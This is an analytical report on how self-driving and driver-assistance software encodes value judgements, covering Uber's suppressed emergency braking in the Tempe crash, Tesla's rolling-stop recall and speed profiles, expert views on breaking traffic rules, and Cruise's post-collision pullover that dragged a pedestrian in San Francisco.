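Counting the slight slowing already under way would reduce the 35 mph to about 30. The last two rows are optimistic, since real brakes need a moment to build up force. The results also depend on the car's distance from Herzberg. The Conversation, using the NTSB's preliminary figures, put the car about 25 metres away at 1.3 seconds before impact, and immediate braking at 7 m/s² from there would have slowed it to about 11 mph. All the estimates assume that Herzberg would have been in the same place, but a braking car would have arrived later, giving her time to walk perhaps another half a metre.

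By this arithmetic, the car would still have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 mph if Uber had dropped the delay and the final step but kept its jerk limit. That limit looks like a comfort setting, but it mattered as much as the rules that drew most of the criticism. The software classed the crash as unavoidable based on Uber's limits, but a car using its full brakes might have stopped in time or nearly so.

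The rule also meant that a small difference in warning distance could greatly change how the car braked. A car travelling at 43 mph needs nearly 40 metres to stop within both limits. Suppose it cannot steer around a stationary person ahead. If it detects them at 40 metres, it can brake and stop in time. At 39 metres, braking within the limits would still reduce the impact speed to about 6 mph, but under Uber's rule the car would wait for a second and then slow gradually, hitting the person much faster.

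### The case against braking for everything

Uber had reason to worry about false alarms. Templeton points out that a car that braked hard whenever it was unsure would be unusable, and that frequent hard braking is dangerous because other drivers follow too closely. Ladkin also expects needless emergency braking to cause rear-end collisions. Early automatic brakes had a similar problem because their radar could not tell a stopped car from a bridge or an overhead sign.

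Uber's cars did brake when there was no hazard. Business Insider reported that hard braking gave test operators headaches and made one of them badly sick, and that a manager suspended testing on the route after trying it. The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. Rear-end collisions were therefore common, but the NTSB doesn't say how many followed a false alarm, so it's unclear whether suppression would have prevented them. The agency accepted that a brief delay may be reasonable in a system still under development. It objected to combining the delay with a rule against braking merely to reduce harm, when there was little else to protect people.

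In November 2017, according to Business Insider, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard on its own. They wrote that such actions were risky if the operator did not take over in time and other drivers were not paying attention, so "it is better to suppress plans with emergency actions in online operation". This decision appears to be the origin of the rule that the NTSB describes, although the two accounts differ in some details.

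In the email, the engineers counted an inattentive operator as a reason for suppression, but inattention was at least as good a reason against it. If the operator is inattentive, a false alarm may well cause a rear-end collision, but a real hazard will lead to something worse because nobody is left to brake.

Comfort may also have played a part. Two days before the email, a product document had set a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride for a big demonstration at the end of the year, and managers were planning a ride for Uber's new chief executive. Business Insider's sources disagreed about how deliberate the resulting trade-off was. Uber had stopped carrying passengers in its test cars that same month, so in the short run a smoother ride mainly benefited its staff and demonstrations.

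Even if the false alarms justified some delay, they did not justify the same delay everywhere, because a needless stop is less dangerous on an empty road than in heavy traffic. Templeton suggests that a car should require more certainty before braking hard when someone is close behind it, and less when the road behind is empty. Uber's car had rear-facing radars and cameras, so engineers could have tried this.

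### The missing backups

Uber's design depended on the operator, who was watching a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up again about 1 second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

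This kind of inattention is predictable because people are poor at monitoring machines that rarely fail, a problem known as automation complacency, and the operator had completed the route 73 times. Uber also had direct evidence of the problem, having caught 18 operators breaking its phone ban between April 2017 and February 2018, even though its managers rarely checked the cameras facing the driver's seat. In the autumn of 2017, shortly before the engineers' email, Uber had also cut the crew of each car from two people to one. This removed the person best placed to notice a distracted operator, just before Uber came to rely more heavily on operators.

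The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic brakes were another possible backup, but they switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said that the two sets of radars could interfere with each other, and that the car's brake module could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Ladkin considers switching them off defensible, because analysing every interaction between two safety systems can be an enormous task.

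After the crash, Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. Volvo's automatic brakes came on 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17, because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, they cut the impact speed to below 10 mph. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed its sensors worked perfectly. However, Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the scene on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed a lot before hitting it. Uber had replaced Volvo's automatic braking with a system that was in some respects worse at avoiding collisions.

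The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department or formal safety plan. The other contributing factors the NTSB listed were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing.

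The human-factors website Visual Expert objects that the contributing factors leave out the driving system, which failed to identify Herzberg and did not ask the operator to take over in time. This is a fair criticism of the official statement of cause, but less so of the investigation as a whole, because the investigators separately criticised both the software's handling of pedestrians and its braking rule. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with Herzberg's family out of court (Ryan et al., 2024, *What's my role?*).

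### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018. By then it had changed nearly every part of the design described above. The software now kept an object's history when its label changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber had shortened the one-second delay in stages and then removed it. The car now braked in an emergency even if braking could only reduce the harm, and Uber had raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³. Uber had also moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system's braking command should take priority, so the Volvo's own automatic braking system could stay on. Each car again carried two people, and a camera system sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds.

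NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, notes that Uber had planned some technical and operational changes before the crash. Uber also reran the crash in simulation with its September 2018 software. The new version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away and began to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact, though Uber's engineers by then knew exactly which scene the software had to handle.

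Uber reported that false alarms had not increased since it removed the delay. But it was by then testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, where a car needs much less room to stop and rarely has to brake hard. Its experience there does not settle how likely a collision must be before a car travelling at 45 mph should brake hard.

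## Tesla's rolling stop: when may a car break a traffic rule?

From October 2020 until early 2022, some Teslas running a test version of Full Self-Driving (FSD) could pass a stop sign without stopping. Outsiders learned of this "rolling stop" because Tesla described it on a screen in its cars, whereas they learned of Uber's braking rule only after a fatal crash. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes, but despite its name it is a driver-assistance system. The person at the wheel has to supervise it and remains responsible for the driving.

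In January 2022 Tesla recalled the 53,822 US cars that had the rolling-stop function. Its filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, lists the conditions under which the software would let a car roll through a stop sign.

### The seven conditions

An all-way stop is a junction where every approaching road has a stop sign. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a car could pass through one at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) if all seven of these conditions held. Otherwise, it came to a complete stop.

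| Condition | Value it seems to protect | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The driver has enabled the function in the profile settings | The driver's consent | Whether "enabled" means a deliberate choice to roll through stop signs; other road users have no say |
| The car is approaching an all-way stop | The safety of cross traffic, which also has to stop | How sure the software must be that every road has a stop sign |
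| The car is travelling below 5.6 mph | A short stopping distance and a mild impact | Why 5.6 |
| No "relevant" moving cars are detected near the junction | Other drivers' safety and right of way | "Relevant", "near", and whether a car waiting its turn counts as "moving" |
| No "relevant" pedestrians or bicyclists are detected near the junction | The safety of people without a car around them | "Relevant" and "near" |
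| Visibility is "sufficient" | Caution about what the cameras may miss | Sufficient to see whom, and how far away |
| Every road into the junction has a speed limit of 30 mph or less | Less severe crashes and more time to react | How fast people actually drive there |

The speed of 5.6 mph is 2.5 metres per second, so an engineer probably chose a round metric number. The choice is reasonable, since a car braking at 7 m/s² from that speed stops in less than half a metre.

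The terms "relevant" and "moving" are harder to assess than the numbers. Someone standing on the pavement with their back to the road might not be "relevant", but a child in the same place might be. "Moving" is odd because the driver most likely to pull out at an all-way stop is often one who has already stopped, and on a literal reading that car does not count. Tesla's engineers may have handled such cases elsewhere in the code, but a reader of the filing cannot tell.

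Tesla did not explain in the filing what the function was for. Presumably it made the ride smoother, quicker and more like the way many people drive. The time saved is small. A car that brakes from 2.5 m/s to a stop and speeds up again, both at 2 m/s², loses about 1.25 seconds compared with one that keeps rolling, plus the time it spends stopped.

### Tesla's defence and the regulator's objection

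Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that "there were no safety issues". He said the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if it had a clear view with no cars or pedestrians, Claims Journal reported. According to the filing, the function allowed almost three times that speed. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries linked to the function, but this is weak evidence of safety because only a few thousand cars had the software until the end of September 2021, and their drivers could brake if something went wrong.

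NHTSA pointed out that federal law forbids companies from selling vehicles with defects that pose an unreasonable risk, "including intentional design choices that are unsafe". A feature can therefore be defective without malfunctioning. Tesla reported that 100% of the recalled cars had the defect, since all of them worked as designed. The function also appeared to violate state laws that require a complete stop.

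In their public statements, neither side quantified the extra risk. Suppose, for illustration, that the software overlooks a person in the car's path once in every ten million rolling stops. At 1.25 seconds saved per stop, drivers would save about 3,500 hours for every person overlooked. With the car moving at 5.6 mph, that person might step aside or escape with bruises. Whether the trade-off is fair is a moral question, and the people at risk are not the ones who save the time.

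NHTSA could raise the matter because Tesla had stated its design choice in writing. In October 2021 Tesla released an update with three driving profiles, called Chill, Average and Assertive. InsideEVs reported that the on-screen descriptions of both Average and Assertive included the phrase "may perform rolling stops". People discussed it on social media, and NHTSA began asking questions. Its staff met Tesla on 10 and 19 January 2022 to discuss the function and its operating parameters, and on 20 January Tesla decided to disable it. Tesla told owners in *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality* that it had issued the recall "proactively".

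The full list of conditions became public only with the recall, but anyone can now argue that 30 mph is too high or ask what "sufficient" meant. The list also gave Tesla and NHTSA something specific to discuss, and Tesla could remove the function with a software update.

### From seven conditions to five profiles

Tesla now describes its software as an "end-to-end driving network", which learns from examples. The network may therefore learn rolling stops from the drivers it copies. If it does, engineers would have no list of conditions to read and no single function to switch off. To remove the behavior, they would have to change the training data or the training objective, or add a separate check on what the network does.

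In 2022 an owner could have read the seven conditions for a rolling stop, but Tesla's owner's manual now warns drivers, in *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, never to predict where the car will stop or continue through a junction, because its behaviour "may appear inconsistent". The driver is responsible for deciding whether to stop.

Tesla still offers profiles, but they now mainly govern speed and lane changes. In 2025 it added Sloth and Mad Max, the slowest and fastest of the current five. According to the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*, the software may choose a speed that differs from the speed limit, and the driver is responsible for that speed. In *Tesla's FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed*, the journalist Larry Magid reported that only Sloth kept to the limit among the four profiles he tried in a 2024 Model 3.

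| Profile | Tesla's description | What Magid found |
|---|---|---|
| Sloth (default) | Drives under the speed limit | Stayed within the limit |
| Chill | Keeps to slower lanes, with few lane changes | Likely to exceed the limit by a couple of mph |
| Standard | Drives at normal speed and matches the flow of traffic | About 70 mph in a 65 mph zone, and 30 mph in a 20 mph school zone |
| Hurry | Drives faster, with more lane changes | 75 mph in a 65 mph zone |
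| Mad Max | Drives faster than Hurry, with frequent lane changes | Not tested |

The car drove at 30 mph through the school zone, which Magid had checked was empty of children, although its screen showed the 20 mph limit. The software therefore had the correct speed limit but did not follow it.

The default profile is cautious, but once a driver picks another, the car keeps using it. Drivers could also no longer set a maximum speed. Magid quotes Tesla engineer Phil Duan, who wrote that in FSD "almost all user inputs are considered errors". SlashGear's *Man Gets Busted For Speeding* (2026) dates the removal of a cap on speeding to July 2026, well after the update Magid tested, so Tesla may have restored some form of the setting in between. The article also says police stopped a driver in August 2026 for doing 64 mph in a 45 mph zone. He blamed FSD, and the police replied that he was still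 legally responsible.

Version 15, which Tesla began releasing to a first group of drivers in November 2026, contains new value judgements. According to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), the car can slow down when it detects a speed camera. The driver can cancel this with the accelerator, and after two cancellations at the same camera the car no longer slows there. Because the feature responds to cameras rather than to the speed limit, it protects drivers from fines more reliably than it protects anyone from being hit. Tesla has also relaxed its monitoring of the driver's attention in the faster profiles, where a distracted driver has less time to react. Tesla gives no reason for this in the notes.

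### What investigators have to ask for now

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by Teslas equipped with FSD, covering about 2.9 million cars. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists 58 incidents, with 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths. In most of them, the car ran a red light or moved into a lane for oncoming traffic. Several happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action.

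Some of the cars at red lights apparently stopped completely and then drove on, and it is hard to tell why from outside. The software may have misread the light, which would be a factual mistake, or it may have learned from drivers who set off early, which would be closer to a bad value judgement. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asked Tesla for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation, that showed how the software classified the signal and, separately, what it planned to do. Comparing the two would help to distinguish a misread light from a decision to ignore one.

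Tesla asked for more time in January 2026 because its keyword searches had returned many irrelevant records and 8,313 still needed manual review, according to NHTSA (2026). By contrast, Tesla could describe the whole rolling-stop behaviour in seven lines.

Because FSD requires a supervising driver, NHTSA is focusing on whether the car acts too suddenly for the driver to intervene. That is a sensible safety question, but answering it does not settle which traffic violations, if any, a company may design or train a car to commit. By early December 2026, NHTSA had not announced a recall or any other outcome.

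NHTSA is separately investigating whether FSD recognises when glare or dust has degraded its cameras' view, an issue much like the old condition of "sufficient" visibility. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that the agency moved this investigation, which covers about 3.2 million cars, to a more advanced stage in March 2026 after nine crashes, one of them fatal. Outsiders can see little of the evidence, because nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's page were either fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction, as Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found.

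Tesla's driverless taxis have no driver to hold responsible. In October 2026 NHTSA began to consider a petition alleging that they speed in active school zones. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, reports that the evidence consists of three social media videos and four incidents by NHTSA's count, with no crashes. NHTSA estimates the fleet at about 1,000 vehicles and has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate. Six weeks after NHTSA opened the file, Tesla announced "more natural speed handling in school zones" for version 15. "Natural" is even vaguer than "sufficient", since it could mean keeping to the limit or copying people who exceed it.

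Safety statistics are a poor substitute for stating the conditions under which a car may break a traffic rule. Tesla credits version 15 with a 25-fold improvement in critical interventions, but Nedelea notes in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that the company does not give the baseline. In June 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter to NHTSA complaining that Tesla appeared to have promoted FSD with misleading and incomplete figures. Even an accurate average would not show which rules the cars break or who bears the risk.

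Repeated tests would be more useful. A regulator could send a car through a thousand all-way stops in varied light and traffic, then publish its lowest speed at each. The results would show how the car behaves but not why, and the regulator would have to repeat the tests after major updates.

### Overtaking a cyclist across a solid line

Rolling stops and speeding mostly benefit the people in the car. Crossing a solid line to pass a cyclist is a less clear case, because it also gives the cyclist more room. Suryana and colleagues invited 35 experts and put such a case to the 18 they recruited, in online interviews planned for 45 to 60 minutes. They first asked what an automated vehicle should consider when planning a manoeuvre, and which moral aspects matter. The researchers coded the answers separately, resolved disagreements by discussion, and identified 13 categories of reasons, including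 legal compliance, fairness, comfort and risk reduction. Their approach draws on "meaningful human control", the theory that automated systems should respond to relevant human reasons.

The researchers then showed them the video of the car behind the cyclist and asked what would happen next, and why. Some experts expected the car to stay behind because its makers had programmed it to obey the law. Several thought the person inside would lose patience and take control to pass the cyclist, though a passenger in a driverless taxi can't do that.

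Some experts also volunteered what the car should do. Only the law specialist thought it should stay behind the cyclist. Several others wanted it to overtake, arguing that a slow car disrupts traffic and frustrates people, and that a car close behind makes the cyclist uncomfortable.

These answers can't be counted as votes, because the experts were not asked directly what the car should do. The paper presents one expert both as an advocate of strict rule-following and among those who favoured overtaking. The safety arguments are professional opinions without crash data to support them. The car could also spare the cyclist some stress simply by dropping back.

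Suryana and colleagues derive three guidelines from the interviews. First, safety must always come first. Second, the car should act pragmatically where strict compliance interferes with values such as comfort or efficiency, provided safety is fully maintained. Third, obeying the law remains the default, but carefully limited exceptions may be justified when a rule conflicts with a more important value.

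"Fully maintained" is as open to interpretation as "sufficient". In the video, the opposite lane is "currently empty", but how far ahead must it be empty? Suppose the car travels at 14 m/s (50 km/h) and the cyclist at half that speed. Moving from 10 metres behind the cyclist to 10 metres in front takes about four seconds, allowing for the length of the car and the bicycle. In that time the car covers about 55 metres, and so does an oncoming car at the same speed. The lane therefore has to be clear for at least 110 metres, not including any margin for error.

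Tesla could have used the same guidelines to defend the rolling stop, arguing that safety was maintained and that efficiency took priority over the law. NHTSA would have disputed the claim about safety. The guidelines help organise that argument, but engineers would still need a limit on acceptable risk.

### Gerdes's social contract

Chris Gerdes, an emeritus professor of mechanical engineering at Stanford, proposes a much narrower exception. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), he describes work with Ford that began with the carmaker's policy of always following the law. The team asked whether that policy applied to automated driving, and whether a car could ever ethically break a traffic law.

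Their answer builds on the social contract that drivers already have with one another, which appears in the traffic code, appeal court decisions and judges' instructions to juries. The core of this contract is a duty of care to other road users. Drivers fulfil it by obeying traffic law except when they must depart from it to avoid a collision. For example, a car may cross a double yellow line to avoid hitting a cyclist if no traffic is coming. Gerdes argues that such a car may violate the traffic code without breaking the law.

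The same duty limits how the car may avoid a collision. If someone runs a red light, the car should do everything it physically can to avoid hitting them without involving anyone else in the crash. It should not swerve into a driver who was obeying the rules, even if it calculates that this would do less harm. Gerdes considers such calculations ethically dubious and practically impossible.

Gerdes also rejects "naturalistic driving", the idea that an automated car should speed when the drivers around it do. The table compares the two approaches with a literal reading of the traffic code.

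| Case | Guidelines of Suryana and colleagues | Gerdes's proposal | Literal traffic code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling through an empty all-way stop | Allowed if safety is fully maintained | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Driving at 70 mph in a 65 mph zone to match traffic | Allowed if safety is fully maintained | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Crossing a solid line to overtake a slow cyclist | Allowed if safety is fully maintained | Forbidden | Forbidden |
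| Crossing a solid line to avoid a cyclist who swerves, with no oncoming traffic | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |

The two cyclist cases differ in whether the car has a safe, lawful alternative. The car can wait behind a slow cyclist, but it may not have time to stop if a cyclist swerves suddenly. Gerdes's test is easier to apply than a general balancing of values, but what counts as "necessary" still depends on what the software perceives, so a false detection could make the car cross the line needlessly.

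The test also seems too narrow for some ordinary situations. A car at a red light may need to edge forward to let an ambulance through, and a car behind a broken-down lorry may have to cross a solid line or wait for hours. Neither would be avoiding a collision. Legislators, rather than car companies, can set exceptions for such cases, and sometimes do. One of Suryana and colleagues' experts pointed out that in the UK a driver may cross the line to overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 mph.

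### The case for strict obedience

A complete stop gives a driver time to notice someone they have missed. This is a strong argument against Tesla's seven conditions, because the software checked most of them using the same cameras and perception system that might have missed someone. If it failed to detect a pedestrian, the condition about pedestrians counted as met. Uber's software, for example, never recognised Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian. A rule to stop at every stop sign still protects people the software has missed, provided it detects the stop sign.

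Small risks are more serious when many cars take them. Musk told shareholders in December 2026 that FSD had 1.7 million paying customers, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026). That is more than thirty times the number of cars in the 2022 recall. If each customer's car made one rolling stop a day, an error that occurred once in ten million stops would happen about every six days.

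Several experts in the cyclist study valued obeying the law because it makes cars predictable and provides a clear standard when the ethics are uncertain. One thought that automated cars should follow the law at roundabouts even where local drivers routinely ignore it. But the same expert wanted cars to match the speed of surrounding traffic, even above the limit, when keeping to the limit would be more dangerous. This is probably the best argument for flexibility, but it supports an exception for particular roads and conditions, not a profile that speeds past a school.

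Gerdes favors obedience mainly because people use traffic law to hold drivers, and now cars, to account. When a company decides that a full stop is pointless at an empty junction, it decides for everyone who uses the junction. It could instead ask legislators to change the rule. Some rules should probably have almost no exceptions, such as the ban on passing a stopped school bus, which Waymo's cars have repeatedly broken. Where exceptions are justified, engineers can list them in order of priority, like the ranked traffic rules in some experimental planners, so that other people can read and challenge them.

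## The Cruise crash in San Francisco: when pulling over was the wrong fallback

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it began pulling over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) along the road. She survived with severe injuries. The car belonged to Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors. Its software was designed to reach a minimal risk condition, and Cruise had decided in advance that after some collisions this meant leaving the traffic lane.

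Most public information about the crash comes from Cruise's *Informational Filing Concerning Public Release of Quinn Emanuel Investigation Report* (2024), which contains two investigations the company commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined Cruise's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent looked for the technical causes. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University merged their timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). He advises readers to assume that both investigations show Cruise in the best possible light.

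### Two collisions

The robotaxi, which had no passengers, was waiting at a red light in the right-hand lane, next to a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. In the 2.6 seconds she took to cross its lane, the robotaxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph, because its software predicted that she would be out of the way before it arrived. She cleared the lane, but oncoming traffic then stopped her in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking and threw her in front of the robotaxi.

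The pedestrian landed 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, when it was about 6.5 metres from the point of impact. Its software had tracked her only intermittently since the Nissan struck her. The software detected something in the road but sent its first braking and steering commands only 0.25 seconds before impact. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, its left front wheel ran over her, and it stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact.

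Exponent calculated that braking at the moment she landed would have narrowly avoided the collision, although a human driver would probably not have reacted in time. Exponent also states that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. That seems inconsistent with its own figures, since the Nissan hit her more than two seconds before she landed. Koopman adds that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and a slower car would have had more time to stop.

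### A side impact that was not one

After a collision, Cruise's software estimated the severity and chose a response. An emergency stop kept the car where it was, while an "outermost lane stop" allowed it to move to the edge of the road. The choice depended partly on whether the impact was to the front, rear or side, which the software inferred from the object's last tracked position. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors that fed this system detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, bent outwards towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car, recorded a side impact and chose to pull over.

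The software's label for the pedestrian made no difference to what the car did after the collision, although it had mattered a great deal in Tempe. Cruise's collision rules treated every object except motor vehicles and large objects as a vulnerable road user, meaning a person who is not inside a vehicle, so the software already handled this as a collision with a person. The rules still allowed the car to drive on because the impact appeared to be on the side.

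The robotaxi was also in the outermost lane, so it did not need to move even under the rule for side impacts. But Cruise's map showed the edge of that lane in the wrong place, so the software searched for somewhere else to stop. If either the map or the recorded point of impact had been correct, the car would probably have stayed still.

During the pullover the car reached 7.7 mph. One of its wheels spun against the pedestrian's body, and the resulting mismatch in wheel speeds triggered a fault mode that stopped the car 8.8 seconds after the impact, with a rear wheel on her legs. According to the technology writer Luu's notes on Quinn Emanuel's report, the software had diagnosed a failed wheel-speed sensor. Without that diagnosis, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres). A rule written for broken hardware limited the harm, although the software never detected that someone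 was under the car.

### Why Cruise's cars pulled over

A car that stops in a live lane can cause a second crash, and it holds up everyone behind it. Cruise had plenty of experience with such stops. Koopman (2024) notes in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* that city emergency services had complained dozens of times about robotaxis blocking roads and disrupting emergency scenes. NHTSA had been investigating Cruise's cars since December 2022 for braking too hard and becoming immobilised, according to the trade publication The Brake Report.

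Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the resulting design. After a collision, the car was supposed to minimise "safety risks and other disruption to the extent possible". In many cases it would pull out of traffic, and in others stay put, depending on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. This design is sensible for most crashes. If another driver scrapes the side of a robotaxi at low speed, the police and other drivers would want the robotaxi to move to the kerb.

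Koopman suggests that Cruise may have made its cars pull over so promptly because of public criticism of stalled robotaxis, but the only reason given in the published parts of the investigation is to reach a minimal risk condition. That term makes the choice sound more technical than it is. As Koopman points out, a minimal risk condition is not guaranteed to have the lowest possible risk.

Choosing a fallback also means choosing whose risk to reduce. Pulling over protects the drivers behind and spares them a delay, but it endangers anyone lying close to the wheels. Stopping in place protects that person but leaves the drivers behind delayed and at greater risk. Cruise had to decide which group to favour after each type of collision, and it favoured the drivers behind after side impacts, which is how the software classified this crash. That choice is questionable even when the classification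 is correct, because a person hit by the side of a car can fall beneath its rear wheels.

Cruise's separate rules for faults reflect a similar preference. They ranked faults by how much driving ability the car had left. The car would pull over after a moderate fault, and would stop quickly in its lane only if it lost its main driving system completely. That order makes sense for a breakdown, when there is usually nobody under the car. After a collision someone may be, so the car's ability to move is a poor guide to whether it should.

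### Evidence the software did not use

The table lists the main signs that a person might be under the car. Times are in seconds from the robotaxi's impact with the pedestrian, and the car began to pull over at 1.83 seconds.

| Time | Evidence | What the software did with it |
|---|---|---|
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision | It did not consider that they might hit each other |
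| −2.9 | A camera recorded the Nissan hitting her | It began to lose track of her within a second |
| −0.41 | Something was in the car's path and a collision was imminent | It braked and steered, but later recorded a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel ran over her, triggering the anti-lock brakes | It kept the side-impact classification |
| 0 to 8.8 | A side camera showed her feet and lower legs | It detected her legs briefly but did not classify or track them |
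| 3.8 | A wheel spun against her body | It registered a loss of traction |
| 5.8 | The wheels had turned by different amounts | It treated this as a fault in the car and stopped |

Most of this evidence was available before the car moved off. Some of it is ambiguous on its own, since anti-lock brakes also activate on slippery roads. But a pedestrian had disappeared from tracking a few metres away, the car had then hit something in its path, and a wheel had gone over it. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

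Engineers could have used this evidence without a perfect detector of trapped people. A simple rule could have kept the car stationary after any impact if a recently tracked pedestrian was unaccounted for. Koopman similarly recommends allowing for people who have dropped out of tracking. Software often loses track of people in crowds, so a car that stopped every time would be useless, but few of those losses coincide with a collision.

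The car's inability to predict a crash between two other road users is harder to fix, and Cruise's staff were not inclined to regard it as a fault. After meeting with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the day after the crash, they agreed in messages quoted by Luu that the regulator's questions about anticipating such crashes were an "insane hypothetical", even though one had just happened. Cruise did not need to foresee this particular sequence to choose a safer fallback, because many kinds of collision can leave someone on the ground beside a car.

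### What it would have cost to stay still

In this crash, staying still would have had almost no downside. The Nissan had stopped in the next lane, the speed limit was 25 mph, and the robotaxi was already in the lane its rule required. It had sent a request to Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona, but the software did not wait for a reply.

Remote staff connected within about five seconds of the impact, while the car was still pulling over. According to notes from an internal Cruise review, one of them saw the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet and could "see and hear the bumps". If the car had waited, a staff member would probably have had that information about three seconds after it stopped. Remote staff could have corrected the software's mistake, but the design gave them no chance to do so.

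In other crashes the answer is less obvious. In the threshold formula, p is now the probability that moving would injure someone near the car, and D is the harm from staying in the lane unnecessarily. Suppose staying means blocking a lane for 10 to 15 minutes, which is how long Cruise's field staff took to arrive that night. With L = 1000 and a high D of 100, the car should stay when p is above 100/1100, or about 9%.

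Cruise's category of vulnerable road users also included unidentified small objects, such as a bin or a fallen branch. Suppose that one in ten of the things struck in this category is a person, and that half of those people end up within reach of the wheels. Then p is 5%. Moving has an expected harm of 0.05 × 1000 = 50 and staying has one of 0.95 × 100 = 95, so the formula favours pulling over. Asking a remote assistant is better than either if the answer is reliable and the harm from waiting is less than 50. A pause of a few seconds, or even a minute, should do far less harm than blocking the lane for a quarter of an hour.

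These numbers are invented, but they show why a car doesn't always have to choose between stopping in the lane and pulling over. It can stop first and move once someone has checked. Koopman recommends a brief wait for remote assistance after a collision, even under public pressure to keep traffic moving, and says that no car should move until the position of every vulnerable road user is known.

The pause would still be risky on a fast road, where another car could hit the stationary one within seconds, and it would fail if the connection dropped or nobody was free to answer. A company would need a different rule for those cases. On San Francisco's streets, however, collisions with pedestrians were so rare that pausing after each one would have added few stops. NHTSA reviewed 2,759 reports about how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians and after collisions, and found only five in which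 a car had hit a pedestrian. Waiting after impacts with unidentified objects would have added more stops, though the number isn't in the published documents.

### What the recall changed

In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 driverless cars. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Improperly Respond After a Crash* (2023) states that extra movement after a crash can injure someone or cause another crash. To fix this, Cruise updated its "Collision Detection Subsystem", and said the car would have stayed still on 2 October if it had had the update.

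Cruise did not say how the update achieved this. The subsystem both classified collisions and selected the response, so engineers might have corrected how it located an impact, changed the rule for side impacts, or both. The filing describes the defect as pulling over when that "is not the desired post-collision response", which suggests that Cruise still wanted its cars to pull over after other collisions and had mainly improved how the software distinguished between the cases. The filing does not mention the map error or any requirement to wait for remote assistance. As far as the public record shows, the software would still have determined without human input whether to move the car after a crash.

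Cruise estimated that without the update, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet of 950 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would cover 10 million miles in about three and a half months and 100 million in just under three years. On the day after the crash, Cruise's safety and engineering teams had asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify doing so, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". Cruise did not have an estimate of the recurrence rate until 26 October, and it paused driverless operations that day.

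### Who could examine the decision to pull over

For several weeks, few people outside Cruise knew that the car had moved again after the impact to pull over. The company told reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, and kept saying so after its leaders knew about the dragging. In meetings with NHTSA and the DMV on 3 October, staff tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and did not mention the second movement. Notes from their preparation show that a company lawyer considered that movement the "biggest issue". City officials, who saw the video clearly that afternoon, noticed the movement and asked about it, but they had no power to regulate robotaxis.

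Quinn Emanuel found no proof that staff had intended to mislead regulators. But because staff left out the car's second movement, regulators could not ask why Cruise had programmed the car to make it. On 24 October, the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, effective immediately (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023).

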